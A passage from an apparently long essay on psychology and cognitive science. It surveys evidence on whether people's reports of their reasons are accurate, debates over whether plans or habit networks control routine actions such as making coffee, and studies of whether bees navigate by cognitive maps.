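| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | about the same as readers | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | about the same as readers | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | about the same as readers | 0.77 |

The readers' reports about intelligence were very accurate, but so were those of people who had read nothing. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent, and that knowledge is enough to produce an accurate report. The readers' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they observed their own thinking. The result also shows that the test worked, because people who gave good answers got high scores.

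A tie near zero is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that the test worked. The readers may have scored badly because they had no access to their reasons, or because the "real effects" were a poor standard to judge them by. There is some reason to suspect the standard, because each woman read only one version of the file and Nisbett and Bellows could estimate effects only by comparing group averages. Suppose Anna warms to people who spill coffee and Beth is put off by them. Both could report this correctly, but their reactions would cancel out, and the experiment would record no effect of coffee. Each correlation also rests on only five facts, so one or two odd results could change it a lot.

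The last column of the table partly makes up for this. It shows that readers and observers made largely the same mistakes, which suggests a common source. Two students who both get 10% in an exam may have made different mistakes, but if they made the same ones, they probably learned from the same bad textbook. However, these are also correlations between group averages, and averaging removes whatever was individual in each woman's report. The result where both groups were accurate has a different limit. A reader who observed her own thinking and an observer who reasoned from a theory would both be right, so the experiment couldn't tell them apart.

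*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that relying on the similarity between subjects and observers confounds the test, and that Nisbett and Wilson's data may reflect demand characteristics, which are hints in an experiment about the answers the experimenter wants. Nisbett and Wilson had partly conceded this, acknowledging that a student shown a passage about a crib and asked how it affected her may feel she ought to say it did. They also accepted that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

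### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the fifteen rounds used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed the swap at the time on about 13% of these rounds, or about a quarter if suspicions voiced later are counted. When they did not notice, they usually went on to explain the choice. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

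Some of these people mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the face in their hand had. Those features cannot have caused their choice, because the woman they chose did not have them. These people were confabulating, which means that they gave a false account without realising it was false. Johansson and colleagues also found that explanations from swapped and ordinary rounds differed little in confidence, detail or emotion.

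This doesn't show that people also make up their reasons on rounds without the trick. Someone who is holding the face she chose may correctly remember that its smile attracted her. The trick gave people false evidence about what they had done, from a source they had good reason to trust. Explanations can also sound alike even when people produce them in different ways.

Split-brain patients provide a more extreme case. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter then flashes a picture to one side of the patient's view, only the opposite half of the brain sees it, and in most people only the left half can speak. In the best-known test, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his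 right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. P.S., whose left hemisphere had not seen the snow, explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The experimenters knew what had prompted each hand's choice, and the surgery had kept information about the snow scene from the speaking half of P.S.'s brain. So a person can give a reason promptly, with no sign of guessing, when he has no access to the cause. Gazzaniga called the process that composes such reasons the "interpreter". But P.S. explained the chicken correctly in the same answer in which he confabulated about the shovel. If everyone has an interpreter, it may often receive the right information. Surgery guaranteed that P.S.'s lacked it for the shovel,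 but researchers are still trying to find out whether the information is available in people with intact brains, and a handful of patients with a history of severe epilepsy can't settle that question.

### Thinking aloud, and asking why

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposes that people can report only information that is in their short-term or long-term memory. In this model, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only about four familiar items. Some of it also reaches long-term memory, and the rest is soon lost. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head may have "315" in mind after multiplying 45 by 7, so she can report it. When she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes to mind without intermediate steps, so she has none to report.

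The effect of speaking depends on the instruction. Thinking aloud should not change a person's thinking if her thoughts are already in words, but it may slow her thinking if she has to turn images into words. If she has to explain herself, she must look for information she would not otherwise have attended to, and this can change what she does.

Ericsson and Simon cite experiments that fit these predictions. Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud while they worked out which feature distinguished the correct letter in each pair, and 20 people do the same in silence. The two groups solved about as many problems, though those who spoke took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions, and later did better on a harder version. Apparently, they planned more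 because they had to give reasons. Their reasons may have been true of the moves they made, but they would have made different moves if nobody had asked.

Explanations also become less reliable with delay. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes 8 to 10 seconds of processing, so much of what people attended to is gone by the time anyone asks. After a long series of similar problems, people also confuse one with another. If asked how they did "these tasks" in general, they may combine a few remembered cases with their beliefs about how the tasks should be done. Leading questions make reports even less reliable, because anyone can say yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" People who mention unprompted that they were trying to get X first are more likely to be remembering it.

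As a task becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so an expert may be able to say less about them than a beginner. This explanation fits the catchers and typists well.

Karpf's experiment shows that talking did not disturb people's problem solving. It doesn't show that what they said was true or complete, which Ericsson and Simon treat as a separate question. Ericsson and Simon also concede to Nisbett and Wilson that reports are inaccurate when experimenters ask about information that people never attended to, so that they have to infer an answer. The shoppers explained their choice of stockings as soon as they had made it, so delay was not the problem. If they had never attended to the order of the stockings, a better interviewer would not have got them to report it. The two sides still disagree about how common such cases are.

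*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, disputes what the stocking case tests. It argues that sceptics mistake the psychological causes of a mental process for the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the pairs, hesitated between two and settled on the last one, without knowing why she preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson's study doesn't show that such a report would be wrong.

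This seems a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't improve her account of the causes, because position was one of them and she denied it. It is harder to say whether her stated reason was false. If she claimed that the pair on the right had a finer knit than the others, she was mistaken, since all four were the same. But perhaps its position made the knit look finer to her, and she chose it for that reason. Then "the knit looked finer" would be true, and would only leave out why it looked that way.

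### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

Nisbett and Bellows's readers each judged only one applicant, so nobody could measure what had influenced any particular reader. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, solved this by having each person make 100 choices. Across their five studies, 723 people made choices and 421 acted as observers. In two studies people chose between imaginary homes to rent, and in a third they chose between real movies and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. On each trial, a table described two options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The researchers told people beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each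 attribute. Researchers have since given language models a similar task.

An invented renter shows how the comparison works. Each home has a score x between 0 and 1 on every attribute, and each attribute has a weight w, which is how much it matters to her:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

A computer finds the weights that best account for her 100 choices. These are her fitted weights, and the ones she reports are her stated weights. An observer who has seen her choices guesses the weights as well. With five attributes instead of nine, the results might be:

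| Attribute | Fitted weight | Renter's stated weight | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Quiet | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Garden | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| View | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| *Correlation with fitted weights* | | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| *Average gap from fitted weights* | | 0.12 | 0.28 |

One person overstates how much quiet matters to her choices and understates how much size does, but she knows which attributes matter and which hardly do. The correlation between her stated weights and the actual ones would still be 0.89 if she halved all her numbers, so Morris and colleagues also calculated the average gap between the two.

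Her choices can also reveal her method. Suppose home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for quiet, home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, and they are otherwise the same. If she uses the formula, these two attributes add 0.84 to A's total and 0.99 to B's, so she picks B. She might instead take a shortcut and note only which home is better on each attribute. Then A gets the full 0.9 for size and B the full 0.6 for quiet, so she picks A. Morris and colleagues looked for this shortcut and two others: deciding on a single attribute, and treating all the attributes she cares about as equally important. Combining the shortcuts gave six possible methods, including the full formula.

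The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Excluding everyone who used a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

In Marr's terms, people were better at reporting what they were computing than the algorithm they used. Only 35% and 36% of people in the studies of homes, and 47% in the study of movies, correctly reported the method that best fitted their choices, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. When people in the first study rated how far they had used each shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.34, not far below the 0.42 expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the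 questionnaires about self-insight predicted who would do well.

The observers had more information than Nisbett and Wilson's did. Each one saw all the choices of one person and earned money for describing them accurately. Their guesses still correlated less well with the fitted weights than people's own reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, with average correlations of about 0.63 and 0.32. The people who had made the choices were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method. People's own reports therefore added information that a well-informed outsider could not supply.

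These results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their predictions averaged 0.44, and none exceeded 0.80. Their prediction about method, 36%, was much more accurate.

People may have been more accurate than the observers only because they already knew their own tastes. A woman who has always hated noise could have said how much weight she gives to quiet before making any choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can have such private knowledge, but did not count it as access to the process of choosing. Morris and colleagues reply that people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and that observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and so on did no better than other observers. But this evidence is rather indirect,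 since a person can know that she hates noise without having rented many homes.

A better test is to change what a person wants and see whether her report changes too. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* describes five experiments with 2,191 people. People's reports of their motives matched their choices better than observers' inferences did. Some of the experiments also shifted people's social preferences, and their reports changed accurately in response. People can't have been reciting an old description of themselves, though they might have inferred the change from their own recent choices.

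### When a person's account is likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to bring to mind, and when there are few other plausible causes. They expected mistakes when the cause is order or position, tone of voice, or something that did not happen, such as someone failing to smile. They also thought that people would overlook small causes of large effects, so that an insomniac would blame stress before an overheated bedroom.

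They knew that some people, such as stockbrokers judging shares and clinical psychologists making diagnoses, report their weights fairly accurately. They put this down to training, because these people had learned how much each factor should count and could repeat it. That explanation does not fit Morris's renters well, because nobody had taught them how much a kitchen should count against a quiet street, and observers from the same culture did worse.

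Ericsson and Simon's conditions explain the renters' answers better. The renters had the attributes in front of them in words, had to compare them deliberately, and answered questions about the same attributes soon afterwards. A catcher responds to an unnamed cue without deliberating. But renters and catchers differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which condition matters most. Morris and colleagues suggest testing one condition directly, by guiding some people to attend to their own thinking while they choose.

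People also describe their motives less accurately when the truth is unflattering. In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, notes that people can report some elementary mental events, such as where they directed their attention while searching a display. He considers it an open question whether this ability is on the same continuum as the self-knowledge that social psychologists study.

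People can also report some causes of their behaviour accurately while being unaware of others. One of Morris's renters could have stated all nine weights correctly and still have favoured, without knowing it, whichever home came second in the table. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the homes, so this habit would not have distorted the weights much, and none of their questions about weights or methods would have revealed it.

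## Whether plans and recipes control routine action

A cook who makes the same soup every evening may be following a recipe stored in her memory, even if she never says it to herself. If she is, reciting it gives a true account of how she cooks. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram made this idea precise in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They defined a plan as a hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of its operations, and they compared plans to computer programs.

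The basic unit of a plan in Miller, Galanter and Pribram's *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* is the TOTE ("test, operate, test, exit"). Someone hammering in a nail tests whether its head is level with the wood. If it sticks out, she hits it and tests again, stopping once it is level. Hitting the nail consists of lifting the hammer and bringing it down, and hammering is itself part of a larger job, such as putting up a shelf. Adding salt and tasting until the soup is right has the same form. A cook who salts by taste could therefore have a plan in this sense, but it would differ from the recipe she recites.

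### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already attacked a stronger claim in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a rule and then applies it. On this view, a chef would have to recite her recipes to herself before she could cook by them. Ryle pointed out that consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. The chef might pick the wrong recipe, or misjudge what "simmer gently" means for the pot in front of her. If she can act intelligently only after consulting a rule, she needs a second rule for consulting the first, a third for consulting the second, and so on without end, so she could never start cooking.

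So at some point people must apply a rule without consulting another. This refutes the doctrine, but plans could still control action. A computer that reaches an "add" instruction adds two numbers because of how its circuits work, without a further instruction on how to follow the first. In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used this kind of argument to defend explaining behaviour by stored instructions. A plan can control what a person does as long as it ends in steps that her nerves and muscles carry out without a further plan. Ryle's argument doesn't settle where those steps begin, so a recipe could control every movement of the cook's spoon or only which ingredients she buys.

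### Two navigators

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought that plans control action much less than psychologists supposed. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) opens with a contrast that the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin drew between European navigators and those of Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia. The European plots a course before he leaves and then works to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he acts. The Trukese navigator sets out with a destination and steers by the conditions he meets, including the wind, waves, stars and the sound of the water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

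Suchman concluded that nobody steers by a plan alone, because European navigators, like the Trukese, have to deal with the wind and water as they find them. On her view, a plan is a resource that people use to prepare for an action and to account for it afterwards, not the mechanism that produces it. In her example, someone about to canoe down rapids might stop above them and decide to keep left and pass between two large rocks. This plan gets the canoeist into a good position, but once the current takes hold, getting through depends on skill, so describing the plan afterwards leaves out most of what the canoeist did.

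Gladwin's contrast is probably too sharp. His later book, *East Is a Big Bird* (1970), describes navigators on the Micronesian atoll of Puluwat who memorise many star courses as part of their training, though this doesn't settle whether they also have something like a mental map. The canoeist is a better example, but it also shows that a plan used as a resource can still be a cause. Although the plan doesn't determine the paddle strokes, someone who had decided to keep right would have entered the rapids at a different point.

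In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), the artificial intelligence researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman made a related distinction between a plan as a *program*, which specifies each step for a person or machine that merely obeys, and a plan as a *communication*, which works like directions from a friend. Someone told to take the second left after the church has to decide which building is the church and whether an alley counts as a left turn. The directions affect where she goes, but only together with what she knows and sees. Agre and Chapman had earlier built Pengi, a program that played a video game without making plans. It kept track of things by their current role, such as the bee that was chasing it, instead of giving each bee a permanent name.

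In *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon (the Simon of *Verbal Reports as Data*) replied that such programs do use symbols. They argued that if a state inside Pengi stands for the bee chasing it, and Pengi acts on that state, then Pengi is processing symbols. A symbolic system can also check its surroundings again after every step. They seem right that quick reactions do not rule out inner representations. But they counted any pattern that stands for something as a symbol, and by that definition almost anything that registers its surroundings has symbols. Their argument therefore does not help determine whether the recipe is one of the cook's symbols.

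### Two models that make coffee

Psychologists have had a more testable version of this dispute, about how people make coffee and tea. It starts from Karl Lashley's 1951 observation that if each action simply triggered the next, a person could not perform two routines that share an action, because she would not know which one to continue. Someone who takes cream in coffee but not in tea should reach for the cream after stirring sugar into coffee, but put down the spoon after stirring it into tea. The brown liquid and the spoon look the same in both cases, so she needs something that keeps track of the wider task. Lashley called this a schema.

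In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (2000), Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice gave each schema its own unit in a computer model. The top schema is for preparing instant coffee. It leads to goals, such as getting sugar into the coffee, and each goal leads to the schemas that would achieve it, such as one for using a sugar packet and one for using a bowl. The lowest level consists of actions such as picking up, tearing and pouring. A schema receives activation from the schema above it and from suitable objects in view, while rival schemas suppress one another. Cooper and Shallice built this hierarchy by hand, so the model does not explain how people acquire it.

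Botvinick and Plaut (2002), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, a manuscript that they published in 2004, described a neural network that does the same job without any such units. At each step, its input lists the features of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, for example "cup, one handle, brown liquid" and "spoon". Its output is one of 19 actions. Some of these handle objects (pour, stir, tear open) and others move its gaze (look at the carton). An action applies to whatever the network is looking at, an arrangement that Botvinick and Plaut took partly from Agre and Chapman. The input and output are connected through 50 hidden units, which also receive their own activity from the step before:

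hidden(t) = f(A × input(t) + B × hidden(t − 1))

output(t) = f(C × hidden(t))

Here A, B and C are tables of connection strengths, and f maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The most active output unit determines the action. A simulated kitchen then updates the network's input, so after the network pours coffee grounds into the cup, the next input represents the liquid as brown. The term with B is the network's only memory. Without it, the network would choose the same action every time its input represented a cup of brown liquid and a spoon in hand.

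The network learned from four versions of making coffee, which takes 37 steps in the paper's example, and two versions of making tea, which takes about 20. The coffee versions differed in whether the sugar or the cream went in first and whether the sugar came from a packet or a bowl. Another 267 single-step examples showed the network which actions were reasonable for each arrangement of objects. At every step of training, a program compared the network's output with the correct action, and at the end of each sequence it slightly adjusted the connection strengths to reduce the differences. After 20,000 passes through the examples, the network ran by itself 300 times and never made a mistake. In 200 of those runs, an extra input at the first step specified which drink to make. In the other 100, the network received no instruction and made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

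To see how the network kept its place, Botvinick and Plaut compared the patterns of activity in its hidden units. The pattern for each step of adding sugar was nearly the same in coffee as in tea, but the small difference still encoded which drink the network was making. They call this shading. Shading also let a retrained version of the network act as a waiter for three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. This is hard to explain with a hierarchy of schemas, because one schema for adding sugar can't by itself provide for different amounts, and separate schemas for each customer wouldn't capture how much the routines share.

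### Errors under damage

Both models can reproduce absent-minded slips. William James described people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and ended up in bed. Such slips tend to happen when people are distracted and a familiar series of actions could continue in more than one way.

Cooper and Shallice produced errors in routine action by weakening different parts of their model's hierarchy of schemas. When higher schemas sent less activation down, the model left steps out. When rival schemas suppressed each other too little, it repeated itself. Botvinick and Plaut object that the hierarchy needs several kinds of damage to produce several kinds of error. People also sometimes add sugar, go on to something else and then add sugar again, which the model did not do without special additions.

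Their own network needed only one kind of damage to produce slips. After each action, they added random noise to the activity of the hidden units to simulate distraction. With a little noise, the network's errors mostly involved whole subtasks, which it either performed correctly at the wrong time or skipped. For example, it added sugar twice, left it out, or put cream in the tea. Adding cream was its most common error when making tea, and this error became rarer when tea had been more frequent than coffee during training. People also tend to slip from a rare task into a common one.

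With more noise, the subtasks themselves broke up. The network then picked things up and put them down without making progress, much like patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who lose track of everyday tasks after brain damage. As the network got worse, omissions made up a growing share of its errors. The same pattern appears across patients, and Cooper and Shallice's model had not reproduced it. The proportions match less well. At one fairly high level of noise, 77% of the network's errors were omissions. Studies of patients usually find 30–40%, although omissions are the large majority of errors in the most severely impaired. The comparison supports the network as an account of the general pattern, but it doesn't show that patients' errors arise from noise in one shared representation.

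### Whether the network has a plan

Botvinick and Plaut accept that the idea of a schema may be useful for describing what the network does over time, but they say the network itself "contains no schemas at all". In *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* (2006), Cooper and Shallice took this position to mean that schemas and goals are epiphenomenal, at least in routine behaviour.

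Botvinick and Plaut's network has no separate schema that could be causally inert, as a cook's recipe can be. It has a pattern of activity that represents the current stage of the task, and this pattern affects what the network does. In one simulation, Botvinick and Plaut held the input fixed at the end of adding sugar to tea and gradually changed the hidden pattern into the one the network used for coffee. The preferred action switched from putting down the spoon to looking at the cream carton, so intervening on the representation changed the behaviour. The two sides agree that a representation controls the behaviour, but disagree about whether it has parts that correspond to "make coffee" and "add sugar", as a recipe does.

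Removing the "sugar into coffee" goal from the hierarchy would result in coffee without sugar and little other disturbance. The network has no part that could be removed to the same effect, because each of its units contributes to many actions. A person watching either model make coffee could write down the same recipe. In Quine's terms, the recipe fits both models, but only the hierarchy contains anything like it.

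Goals raise the same problem. The network learned to sip when its input shows liquid in the cup and to signal that it is done when the input shows none, so it keeps sipping until the cup is empty and then stops. It behaves as if it contained one of Miller's TOTE units, testing the cup against the goal of finishing the drink, but it has no unit for that goal.

Cooper and Shallice answered that people are more flexible than habit alone would allow. They concluded that an adequate account of flexible behaviour needs explicit schemas and goals that form a hierarchy and have causal effects. Suppose someone making coffee reaches for the sugar bowl and finds it empty. If her goal is to get sugar into the coffee, she can look for another way to achieve it, such as using a packet from a drawer, even if she has never made coffee that way. A habit would help her only if the new situation resembled one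 she had learned to handle.

Botvinick and Plaut anticipated part of this objection. They say that networks of this kind can learn that two methods are interchangeable and combine them into sequences that never occurred in training, though they cite only unpublished observations for this. They also accept that people sometimes represent goals explicitly, and that planning and recovering from errors would probably require additions to the model. But they doubt that all routine action depends on goals, since some of it, like going for a walk, has no obvious goal.

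Botvinick and Plaut (2006) then published a short reply, *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, complaining that their critics had mistaken superficial features of one program for the theory behind it and had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected this defence in their own short reply, *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, and raised concerns about several of the changes that Botvinick and Plaut had made to their program. Both complaints have some merit. The failure of one 50-unit network shows little about networks in general. But if its defenders can change the program whenever it fails, the general theory predicts very little, and only particular versions of it can be tested. One of those versions made an unexpected prediction about people.

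### Interrupting people who are making coffee

The prediction concerns someone who is adding cream to her coffee after putting in sugar. When she finishes, she must remember that the sugar is already in, or she will add it again. The network made more errors when it was disturbed in the middle of adding the cream than at the end, although an interruption might be expected to do most harm at the end, just before she needs to remember.

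The network has one hidden pattern for pouring cream when the sugar is in and another for when it isn't. The two are distinct at the beginning and end of the subtask but more alike towards the middle, where the network takes the same actions either way. A burst of noise there can easily turn one into the other. If the sugar is in but the pattern switches to the one for no sugar, the network still pours and stirs the cream correctly, then goes back for more sugar several steps later. In the simulation, a single burst near the end of a subtask caused no errors, while an equally strong burst in the middle caused many, which appeared at the next boundary between subtasks.

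Botvinick and Bylsma (2005), in *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, tested this by having people make coffee repeatedly and interrupting them often. As predicted, slips were more likely after an interruption in the middle of a subtask than after one at the end. Even when interruptions came at the worst moments, the error rate reached only 4%.

This result favours the network, which predicted a surprising effect that the existing hierarchical models had not, before anyone had looked for it. But the result addresses a narrower point than the one in dispute. It suggests that people's sense of where they are in a task changes from step to step and is more fragile at some steps than at others. A hierarchical model might show the same effect if its units kept track of their place less reliably in the middle of a subtask. The experiment also did not test the role of the recipe, because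 nobody changed what the participants believed about making coffee and then looked at whether they made it differently.

Other research on interruptions suggests that goals help control routine action. In *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) studied a slip in which people achieve their main goal but forget a final step, as when someone takes the copies and leaves the original in the photocopier. These errors were most frequent when the interruption came just before the forgotten step. Li and colleagues explain this with a model in which goals are items in memory that fade while a person is busy with something else. The effect of timing seems to be the opposite of that in the coffee study, but the results could both be right, because a final step that people tend to forget anyway differs from a choice between subtasks.

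Errors also provide only indirect evidence about what people do when nothing goes wrong. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal made this criticism of earlier work in *The time course of routine action* (2005), and had people make coffee in a virtual kitchen so that they could also study the timing of correct actions. They later proposed a compromise in *The Goal Circuit Model* (2014), which joins a recurrent network that learns routines to a separate system with explicit goals. The goal system directs actions at first, and the network takes over with practice, but the goal system can still intervene at any point.

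Clay Holroyd and colleagues scanned people's brains during the coffee task in *Human Midcingulate Cortex Encodes Distributed Representations of Task Progress* (2018). They found that activity in one region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes changed over the sequence much as the patterns in a recurrent network did. This is some evidence that the brain keeps track of a task as the network does. But a scan cannot show that people rely on those patterns to choose their next action, and it does not rule out goals represented elsewhere.

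### Three ways to have a recipe

The debate tends to treat three situations as one, though they call for different answers. In the first, a novice cooks from a printed card. In the second, someone recalls a memorised recipe as she cooks. In the third, an experienced cook recites a recipe she no longer uses.

The card affects what the novice does. If a misprint replaces "teaspoon" with "tablespoon", her soup will be too salty. Ryle's regress doesn't rule this out, because she can read and measure without consulting instructions for doing so. Her use of the card fits Agre and Chapman's idea of a plan as a communication better than the idea of a plan as a program. The card doesn't specify which jar holds the salt or what to do when the pot boils over, and if she knows a little about food, she may notice the misprint and ignore it.

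The memorised recipe is closest to what Miller, Galanter and Pribram had in mind. It can control the cooking as the card does if the cook retrieves each instruction and acts on it, but that is harder to establish. Distracting her is a poor test, because distraction causes slips in both the hierarchy and the network. If she forgets the sugar while someone is talking to her, she may have lost her place in a recipe or in a habit that contains no recipe. A better test would be to teach her a changed recipe and see whether her soup changes when she is not trying to be careful.

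The experienced cook would fail that test, and Suchman's view fits her best. She can use the recipe to explain her soup to guests, and perhaps to teach a beginner, but it no longer affects how she cooks. If she learned by following it, though, it supplied the examples that formed her habit, much as the correct sequences trained the network. Her soup might taste different now if her teacher had given her a different recipe. She would then be giving a faithful account if she said she learned the soup from this recipe, but a false one if she said she follows it.

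A cook can also switch between these situations in one evening. She may make the soup as she always does until a guest says he can't eat dairy. She then has to work out what the cream is for and what could replace it, and she may go through the recipe line by line to find out. For that part of the meal, her recipe does guide her actions.

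## Whether people and animals navigate by a map in the head

Gladwin's Trukese navigator could not describe his course. He may have steered by a map in his head that he had no words for, or he may have had no such map. Psychologists call such a map a cognitive map, a term Edward Tolman introduced in 1948 to explain how rats find their way through mazes. Tolman used the term loosely, but in the strict sense it means a single representation that gives every known place a position in the same set of coordinates. An animal with such a map could work out the distance and direction between any two of those places, even if it had never travelled from one to the other. The classic prediction is therefore that it can take a new shortcut.

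Tolman and his colleagues reported such shortcuts in 1946. They trained rats to reach a food box by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and offered twelve others. About 36% of the rats chose the one that led most directly to where the food had been, compared with the roughly 8% expected by chance. But a lamp marked the food box throughout, so the rats could have headed for the light. *Navigating space and the developing mind* credits Tolman's idea with inspiring the research that later found map-like activity in the brain, but concludes that his shortcuts did not prove that cognitive maps exist.

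### A shortcut without a map

Removing the lamp would not have been enough. Suppose an insect has its nest at (0, 0) and knows two food sites, A at (300, 0) and B at (0, 400), in metres east and north of the nest. It has visited both, but always from the nest. One day it finds nothing at A and heads straight for B. If it remembers both positions, it can find the way by subtraction:

B − A = (0, 400) − (300, 0) = (−300, 400)

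distance = √(300² + 400²) = 500 m

The direct route is 500 m long and runs about 37° west of north, while going back through the nest would take 700 m. The insect needs only two remembered vectors (distances with directions) and a way to subtract one from the other. It does not need to know anything about the ground in between.

An animal can take a shortcut between two food sites using only one remembered vector. Ants and bees combine the directions and distances they have travelled into a running estimate of their position relative to the nest, a process called path integration. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a simulated insect that stores one vector for each food site. As it walks, it keeps subtracting its current position from the stored vector of the site it wants to reach, and heads in the resulting direction. When it finds site A empty, its motivation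 to visit A weakens and its motivation to visit site B takes over. Path integration has tracked its position on the walk to A, so the same subtraction sends it straight to B. The network controlling the insect cannot subtract one stored vector from another, and its memory of A plays no part in the shortcut.

Suppose an experimenter picks up the insect at A and puts it down 200 m to the north, at (300, 200). Its path integration does not register the move, so it still walks (−300, 400) and stops at (0, 600), 200 m north of B. An insect that recognised the release point and knew its position on a map would instead walk (−300, 200), about 361 m, and arrive at B.

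### Honeybees that get home anyway

In a study published in 2005, Randolf Menzel and his colleagues carried honeybees in this way and tracked them by radar. The bees had several days to learn the surroundings of their hive, and then learned to fly to a feeder, for example to the east. The researchers caught them as they were about to leave the feeder and released them north of it. The bees first flew west, which would have taken them home from the feeder. They then searched in widening loops, and most eventually turned and flew directly to the hive. A few went to the feeder first. Menzel's group concluded that the bees had recognised where they were and worked out a course from a map.

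*Navigation outside of the box* describes later flights by bees that knew one feeder from experience and had learned about another from a waggle dance, with which a returning bee signals the direction and distance of food. The bees took shortcuts between the feeders and the hive, depending on the distance and angle between the feeders. Cruse and Wehner's method might still be enough for a flight from one feeder to the other, if the dance supplies the stored vector and the bee's own flight supplies its current position.

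The carried bees are harder to explain in this way, since path integration alone would leave them lost. Cruse and Wehner gave their simulated bee seven landmarks, each linked to a direction to fly when going home. When the bee came across one while searching, it flew in the linked direction and reached the hive. The bee stored nothing about where the landmarks were relative to one another. To explain the bees that visited the feeder first, Cruse and Wehner had to assume that the urges to fly out and to fly home were both active and alternated. They admit they cannot explain why the urge to fly out was active.

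They also argue that researchers can give up the map, as the more complex hypothesis, if a network without one can reproduce the behaviour. This seems too quick. They switched memories on and off by hand instead of simulating how an insect would learn them, so the simulation shows only that an insect could get home without a map if it had the right memories, not that real bees have those memories and lack a map. Each special assumption about motivation also makes their explanation less simple.

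The two sides still disagreed strongly in 2014, when Cheeseman and colleagues published a paper claiming in its title that their experiment "proves bees use a cognitive map". They had shifted the bees' internal clocks, which bees need to tell direction from the sun, and the bees still found their way home. Critics replied in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* that familiar views of the landscape could have guided the bees. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, describes the bee's memory as a network of places, built from remembered aerial views that the bee associates with compass directions. Cruse and Wehner's landmarks are also views with directions attached, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the bee combines these views into one layout.

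### When stored vectors amount to a map

Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that bumblebees can keep more than one vector in long-term memory. They clipped the bees' wings and had the bees walk between a hive entrance and a feeder at the centre of a round, nearly featureless arena 1.5 m across. The bees took their bearings from polarised light overhead. Polarised light indicates an axis but not which way to go along it, so the analysis treated opposite headings as the same. After three days, the researchers rotated the light by 90°. A bee using its long-term memory would then set off at right angles to the true direction of the hive, while a bee using path integration from the walk it had just made would head towards the hive.

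Six bees made ten trips each under the rotated light. On early trips they searched mainly where the old memory would lead, and on later trips mainly around the real hive. They could have been learning to ignore the old memory and trust path integration, or they could have memorised a new vector. Patel and colleagues tested this with 13 other bees. Once a bee had headed the right way on two trips in a row, they carried it to the feeder so that it had no outward walk to integrate. These bees still headed mostly towards the real hive, so they must have memorised the new vector. They also searched the old location to some extent, which suggests that they had kept the old vector.

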